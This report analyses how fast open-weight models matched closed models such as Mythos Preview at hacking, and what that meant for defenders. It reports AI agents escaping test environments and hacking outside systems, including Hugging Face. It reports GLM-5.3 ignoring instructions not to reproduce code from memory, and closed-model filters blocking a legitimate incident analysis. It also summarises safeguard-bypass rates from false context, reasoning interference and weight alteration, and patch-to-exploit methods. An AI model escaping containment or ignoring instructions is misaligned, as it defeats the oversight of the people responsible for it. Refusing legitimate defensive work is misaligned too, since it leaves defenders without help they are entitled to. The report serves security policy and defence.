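The tests cannot predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026. AISI described their improvement in hacking as among the largest it had seen.

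### One model, several lags

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month and agreed that it was probably the best open model at its release. It found the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, as AISI had on the short tasks, but overall only about as capable as the older GPT-5.2. Z.AI had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. By these comparisons, GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by between two and almost seven months.

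| Measure | Comparable closed model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI's own claim for coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall result | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

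CAISI's result was less flattering partly because of PortBench, a test that CAISI had written and kept private. A model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language, and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works. The table compares PortBench with three public tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench, private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
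| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| ExploitBench, attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| OTIS AIME, school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 36 points on PortBench but by only six on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test that developers can practise for. Practice cannot fully explain the smaller gap, because GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, which is also public but much harder. Every model scored close to 100 on the mathematics test, so the scores could not show which was better.

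Scores also depend on how the tester prompts the model. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.AI for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

To combine the tests, CAISI places models on a scale where a lead of d points multiplies the odds of solving a task by

10^(d/400)

If one model solves a task half the time, a model that is 400 points better has odds of ten to one, so it solves the task 91 per cent of the time. Tasks that nearly every model solves add little information to such an estimate, so old, easy tests have less influence on it. An average of raw scores would have made GLM-5.2 look closer to the frontier.

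### The lag to a home computer

Many people who can download the best open models cannot run them at home. A model with a trillion weights, such as Kimi K2.5, takes up about a terabyte at 8 bits per weight, while a high-end gaming card has around 32 gigabytes of memory. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips.

Smaller models take longer to catch up. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that those able to fit on a gaming graphics card trailed the frontier by up to a year on tests, and probably by more in real use.

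Renting computers for a few hours is cheap, so a criminal does not have to wait for a version of the model that runs on a home computer. But the rental company can close the criminal's account if it notices an attack.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag had shrunk considerably by early 2025. LLaMA leaked 33 months after OpenAI described GPT-3. By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, and DeepSeek released R1 just over four months after OpenAI introduced o1. For a few weeks in 2024 there was no measurable lag, because Meta's Llama 3.1 roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

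Estimates since then disagree about whether the lag has grown or shrunk. The ECI estimate rose from three months to four, but Epoch AI had changed how it averaged, and four months is within the margin of error of the earlier figure. Across the 17 public and private tests in the table of estimates, the lag was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since. AISI found that the lag fell from a range of six to ten months to a range of four to seven. Its comparison is one of the better ones because it used the same short tasks for both years, but the two ranges overlap.

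The trend also depends on the starting date. yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. V3 came out only a month before R1, so a trend that starts with V3 can fall while one that starts with R1 rises. yaroslavvb's analysis also rates every model by today's hard tests, which makes the ranking of the oldest and weakest models unreliable.

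In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the lag between open and closed models keeps halving. They divide the history of language models into three eras, use different tests for each, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. For reasoning models, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, open models passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Three eras are very few for a trend, and only the 4.8-month figure is close to half of 8.5.

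An open model can match the model that began an era and still trail the current leader. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the previous one. At that rate, they would have released three or four more models in the six months it took an open model to pass GPT-5.2.

For hacking, Epoch AI's six to seven months in October looks longer than AISI's four to seven in July, but Epoch AI was counting back from October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind its estimate:

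| Model | Month of release in 2026 | Score for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Mythos Preview | April | 165 |

Closed models therefore passed GLM-5.3's score of 160 in April. On 14 August, Z.AI said it would withhold the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Counted to the end of August instead of October, the lag is four to five months, which does not exceed AISI's estimate.

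No open model had matched Mythos Preview's score by late October, so the lag at that level had already reached about six months. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had meanwhile raised the record for closed models to 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

Overall, the evidence suggests that open-weight models' lag behind closed ones shrank a lot up to early 2025, with no clear trend since. The lag in hacking may have shrunk further, but the evidence for this comes mainly from AISI's two sets of results.

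### Biases in both directions

The largest known bias in estimates of the lag makes open models look better than they are. On private tests the lag was nearly twice as long as on public ones, probably because developers of open models train more heavily on material that resembles the public tests. Everyday use also suggests that test scores overstate how good open models are. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their chosen tests, yet they still preferred Fable for their own work. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, the open models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

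Closed developers' lead is also larger than public test results show. Epoch AI can score only models with enough of these results, and leading developers do not always release their best models. When they do, they may already have had them for months. OpenAI finished training 218 days before it released GPT-4, according to Cloutier and colleagues. This extra lead matters for judging who is ahead, but it gives defenders more time only if the developer lets them use the model early or repairs software on their behalf.

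Other biases make open models look less capable than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker has months to find better prompts and tools, and can train the model further.

Spending more on each attempt can also make a large difference. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete hacking tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and of 10.5 hours with ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that improvement equals

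5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months

of progress. If open models gained as much from a larger budget, a patient attacker could make up for the whole lag against a defender who used a closed model sparingly. Lyptus's figures are for a closed model, though, and GLM-5.2 stalled in AISI's network despite a budget of 100 million tokens.

Private tests can underrate Chinese models, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run the models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty installation can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.AI's published results. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky high score that makes the open models' lag look longer than it is.

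These errors do not simply cancel out. The private tests suggest that the lag for general work is longer than four months. The lag for hacking may be shorter than the published figure, because attackers can spend time and money on a single target.

### What a lag cannot show about rivalry

Competition can bring both releases forward without changing the lag between them. Suppose that without competition a leader would release a model in month 12 and a follower would publish an equally capable one in month 18. If competition makes each of them four months faster, the dates become months 8 and 14. The lag is still six months, but criminals get the capability four months sooner. Defenders who started preparing before the leader's release, as Toner recommends, lose four months of preparation.

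The lag also depends on whether developers choose to release their models' weights. If Alibaba and Moonshot kept their best models closed, the lag would grow even though both companies were as capable as before.

Figures for training compute do not separate the causes either. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, a figure it labels speculative, and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as many. K2.5 came out 5.7 months later and scored 148.2, slightly below GPT-5's 150. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, they would have reduced it over that time by a factor of

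2^(5.7/8) ≈ 1.6

That leaves a factor of about seven. Distillation, good engineering, published research, practice on the tests or an error in the estimate for GPT-5 may each explain some of it. Rivalry gave Moonshot a reason to pursue most of these, but a developer without rivals would also want to save compute. Test scores can't show when Moonshot would have trained and published K2.5 without rivals, so they can't isolate the effect of competition.

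## April to December 2026: the spread of advanced hacking capabilities

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do what an attacker wants. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, and did not put the model on sale, as Chmura (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. Less than five months later, anyone could download Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which did almost as well on some of the same tests.

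### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. By late May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. One flaw had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

That figure counts discoveries, and a flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair. The clearest numbers on repairs come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in an early build of Firefox. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to much more capable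 models and to Mozilla getting better at directing them and filtering out false alarms.

Few software projects can speed up their repairs this much. At its old rate of 30 fixes a month, Mozilla would have repaired only about 140 of the 423 bugs before Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights. Mozilla has paid engineers and a browser that updates itself, but volunteers maintain much of the world's important software, and many hospitals and factories install updates months late.

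### Z.AI's two-week delay

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days after publishing GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, so every improvement came from further training. Z.AI wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during this training. But Axios reported that Z.AI had deliberately let the model practise security tasks.

Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test the model further and strengthen its safeguards. Subscribers to its coding service could use the model from the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). Z.AI limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users. It published a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, on 27 August and the full model the next day.

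KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved. The licence's one unusual security condition requires companies that sell access to AI models and have annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review by Z.AI before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This affects a few large cloud companies, which are not the most likely source of attacks.

OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register to use their best hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this lasting restriction with Z.AI's temporary one.

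Z.AI had strong commercial reasons to keep releasing better models. Its shares rose more than 2,000 per cent between their listing in January and late June, as GLM-5.2 came closer to the leading American models, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. No public evidence shows that investors influenced the release date, and the shares fell 3.6 per cent on the day of the announcement.

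Another company would probably have published a similar model soon anyway. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July, and in CAISI's tests it was better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November. If Z.AI had kept GLM-5.3 closed, defenders might therefore have gained about ten weeks. This is a rough estimate of the effect of Z.AI's decision alone, not of the whole race, since Moonshot was competing too.

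### How long the head start was

In the notation introduced earlier, A is 7 April, when defenders first got Mythos Preview, and R is 28 August, when Z.AI published the weights:

W = 28 August − 7 April = 143 days, or 4.7 months

Z.AI's delay accounted for 14 of those days, about a tenth. American security agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling American models, so imitation as well as release may have helped end the head start.

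The answer changes with the skill in question.

| Skill | First open model to match Mythos Preview | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | GLM-5.2, 16 June, by SecureWorld's account | 70 days |
| Building complete exploits | GLM-5.3, 28 August, approximately | 143 days |
| Epoch AI's overall hacking index | None by late October | More than six months |

The first row is the weakest. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model than Mythos Preview. But finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it, so a model can catch up at finding flaws long before it catches up at exploiting them.

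The head start also went mainly to Glasswing's members. A hospital outside the programme benefited from the 143-day head start only if its suppliers repaired their software and it installed the updates in time. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the model, but its guardrails passed high-risk security questions to a safer model. GLM-5.3 may have been the first tool of this class that the hospital could use freely on its own programs, and it got access on the same day as everyone else.

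### How well GLM-5.3 can attack software

Z.AI published its own results on three hacking tests. CyberGym measures how well a model finds known flaws, while ExploitGym and the third test measure how well it exploits them. The ExploitGym figures are for a six-hour time limit.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, 1,507 tasks | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
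| ExploitGym, solved out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench, 41 tasks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3 had caught up with leading closed models at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them, even though it had more than tripled its predecessor's ExploitGym result.

CAISI published an independent assessment on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. CAISI put it about four months behind the American frontier, according to *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия* (Antipov, 2026). CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, and some of them were available only to a limited group of users. For an ordinary criminal, GLM-5.3 was therefore less than four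 months behind the closed models within reach, or not behind at all.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and sells only closed models. They compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, while GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to zero. Z.AI's figure of 54.4 per cent is consistent with these results because it includes partial credit for each stage of an exploit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

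The difference between 50 and 56 is small enough to be due to chance. In a harder test on other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4 per cent of its runs and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed all 100 tasks.

Anthropic also tried GLM-5.3 on a popular browser without telling the model where to look. Within a day, the model had found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. If someone visited a prepared web page, the attacker could read any file on that person's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's developer and did not name the browser publicly.

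In another experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws in Chrome into a reliable attack. The model worked for eight hours, cost $20.40 to run, and needed only about 20 minutes of an expert researcher's attention. The experiment does not show that a beginner could have done the same.

Other testers reached broadly similar conclusions. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested the model on 13 multi-stage attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

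Irregular also found a reason to distrust high scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, the model relied partly on its memory of the original code. A model can spot a planted flaw by comparing the code with the version it remembers, but this does not work on a company's private software. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Memory cannot explain all of the model's ability, though, because the flaws Anthropic found in the browser were new.

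### How well its safeguards held

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 refused every direct request to attack a remote system when testers made no attempt to get around its safeguards. It refused less consistently when they did.

| What the testers did | Harmful tasks accepted |
|---|---|
| Asked directly | 0% |
| Gave a false context | 64% |
| Interfered with the model's reasoning | 92% |
| Altered the weights | 100% |

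Altering the weights took about $4,400 worth of computing and hardly reduced the model's abilities.

Anthropic reports that the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The comparison favours Anthropic in one respect, because outsiders cannot alter the weights of a closed model. The 100 per cent figure therefore measures the effect of publishing weights more than the quality of Z.AI's refusal training. The 64 and 92 per cent figures are fairer criticism of Z.AI, because a developer can train an open model to better resist such tricks.

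Anthropic has an interest in these results, but outsiders' experience supports them. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Epoch AI, which does not sell models, also met no refusals when it used the model to attack Firefox.

Running the full GLM-5.3 model privately takes expensive equipment. KIberblick lists versions from 217 gigabytes, with serious losses of quality, to 1,508 gigabytes. A computer costing a little over €10,000 could barely hold a medium-quality copy. KIberblick concludes that the release lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone with such equipment could already pay for a commercial model. However, a commercial provider can refuse or ban a customer. Epoch AI rented access to GLM-5.3 from a hosting company, and attackers can do the same without owning any special equipment.

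### Turning Firefox's repairs into attacks

Mozilla's code is public, so anyone can see a repair before Firefox users receive it. Mozilla describes such repairs as ordinary improvements and keeps detailed reports private, usually for several months. But someone who compares the old code with the new can work out what was wrong and attack anyone who still has the old version. Security specialists call the time between publishing a repair and delivering it to users the patch gap.

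Turning a published software patch into a working attack used to take scarce expertise and a lot of time. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* cites the WannaCry attack of 2017, which came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch. It also cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits for eight.

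*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether an open model could do this too. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, the information public on the day of its release, and some basic tools. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. Epoch AI first told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then left it to work alone.

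GLM-5.3's attacks succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) lists the versions as Firefox 156, 157 and 158, plus one small update to each.

The result of six out of six is less general than it sounds, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's remaining protections. Epoch AI reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. The study cost over $100,000 in total, mostly for preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. An attacker would not need all of this preparation, but would need some of it.

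Epoch AI also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Google Chrome, but they failed. GLM-5.3 did produce exploits on ExploitBench, but that test supplies a known flaw in one part of Chrome, whereas Epoch AI attacked the current browser with all its defences. Ament and colleagues caution that the attacks might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open model.

A small calculation shows why these results matter for ordinary users. Let g be the number of days between the publication of a repair and its installation on a user's computer, and e the number of days an attacker needs to build an exploit. The user is exposed for

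max(0, g − e)

With g = 7, an attacker who needs a month is too late. GLM-5.3 needed at most two days, leaving the user exposed for at least five. Mozilla and Google now ship updates every week, but a fix can stay in test versions for more than a week, and some users postpone updates.

The 143-day head start cannot solve this problem, because every fix opens a new patch gap. Fixing flaws faster even makes the problem worse in one way. Each of Mozilla's 423 fixes in April removed a flaw, but also gave attackers a clue they could use against users who hadn't yet installed the new version.

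Ament and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep security fixes private until they can release them, and to move fixes from test versions to final releases faster. Secrecy may not work for long, because models are getting better at reading compiled programs whose source code is not public. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can build exploits from Windows updates. Epoch AI did not test whether open models can do this, and it made no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

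### The attacks of autumn 2026

In April, Chmura predicted that attacks on known but unrepaired flaws would probably increase over the following months. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that users of Russian-language crime forums were discussing GLM-5.2. These discussions show that criminals were interested in open models before GLM-5.3 existed, but not that they had used them in successful attacks.

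On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. It said the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. This is the most direct official statement linking the wave of attacks to open models, but the centre did not say what share of the attacks used each source. The timing is consistent with either source, since GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which resellers could have offered, on 3 September.

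The Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. If that is right, most attackers were using AI for routine break-ins that did not require GLM-5.3's ability to build new exploits, and an older open model could have done much of the work.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen about eightfold. Many people think AI played a part in these breaches, but the count does not show which attackers used AI or which models they used. Reports can also rise for other reasons, for example when one break-in at a shared supplier affects many companies.

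On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. The warning confirms that the problem extends beyond Britain and Japan, but not that the attackers used open models.

An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October its developers shipped urgent repairs for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI's and Google's models, according to The Next Web. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would build exploits before website owners could install the repairs. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

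By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation. Closed models and honest researchers started the emergency, and no public evidence ties the attacks on the decoys to an open model. The fear of fast exploits was still reasonable, and Epoch AI's Firefox results appeared eight days after the repairs. Faster exploits burden defenders with such precautions even when the feared attack does not come.

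Closed models have also caused break-ins directly. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions several cases from the summer in which AI agents, some belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic, escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. An investigator who sees an attack by an AI agent therefore cannot assume that a criminal with an open model is behind it.

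The evidence that AI made attacks more common in autumn 2026 is fairly strong, and the evidence that open models contributed is moderate. Nobody has published a figure for how many attacks would not have happened without open models. Such a figure would be hard to get, because a developer receives no records when someone runs its model privately, while a company like OpenAI can search its own logs.

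### Open models as defensive tools

One of the escaped agents' targets was Hugging Face, the site where Z.AI and many other developers publish their weights. In July an AI agent broke into part of its systems and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face first noticed the break-in with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. The company then wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder.

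Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that this allowed it to finish in hours work that would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis didn't send any of the stolen credentials outside the company's systems, as it might have with an outside provider.

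When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know which model the intruder had used. It later emerged that OpenAI's closed models had carried out the break-in. An open model helped with the defence.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable private model ready before they need one, but wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. KIberblick mentions a similar case from August, in which a commercial model refused to help an open-source maintainer analyse a flaw in their own software.

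These cases show a real drawback of filters that cannot distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They are weaker evidence for publishing every new capability. Hugging Face needed a model that would read attack code, and GLM-5.2 could do that without being good at building exploits. Closed developers could also have approved the company as a trusted user in advance, though approval takes time and a small business may not get it.

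Stronger open models help find software flaws. Z.AI said in August that GLM-5.3 had found more than 2,400 flaws in 269 software projects, about half of them of medium severity or worse. Z.AI also launched OpenVuln, a service that searches a project's code for flaws. The security company Aikido adapted GLM-5.3 into a tool that customers can run without sending their code to anyone else. In Aikido's test, the full GLM-5.3 found 25 of 32 known flaws in at least one of three attempts.

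A piece in Lawfare makes a blunter version of Toner's argument, that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should put better security ahead of export bans and guardrails. The spread of GLM-5.3 supports the first claim. But Mozilla's record in April shows that even a temporary restriction, in this case Anthropic's, has value when defenders use the time well.

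### The next capability

By December, closed models were much better at hacking than Mythos Preview. On 1 December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was hardened, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models had to do original security research to succeed. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

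The task was easier than a real attack because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat even AISI's small, weakly defended network.

If past lags held, an open model could match these results in the first half of 2027. The dates below are extrapolated from the 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, AISI's estimate of four to seven months, and the six to seven months that Barry reports for Epoch AI's index. They are not forecasts based on any known model.

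| Assumed lag | Open match for GPT-6 Astra, released 3 September 2026 | Open match for GPT-6.2 Astra, released mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 143 days | Late January 2027 | Early April 2027 |
| 4 to 7 months | January to April 2027 | March to June 2027 |
| 6 to 7 months | March to April 2027 | May to June 2027 |

The first column matters more to defenders, because GPT-6 Astra could already take over the network. An open model might match it later than these dates, since GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by almost seven months in AISI's older network, a longer lag than on short tasks. The Chinese government might also stop a developer from publishing such a model. But Z.AI more than doubled its model's exploitation scores in about two months without building a new base model. On 5 December, defenders had about four weeks left before an open model matched GPT-6 Astra, according to the shortest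 of these estimates, which assumes a four-month lag.
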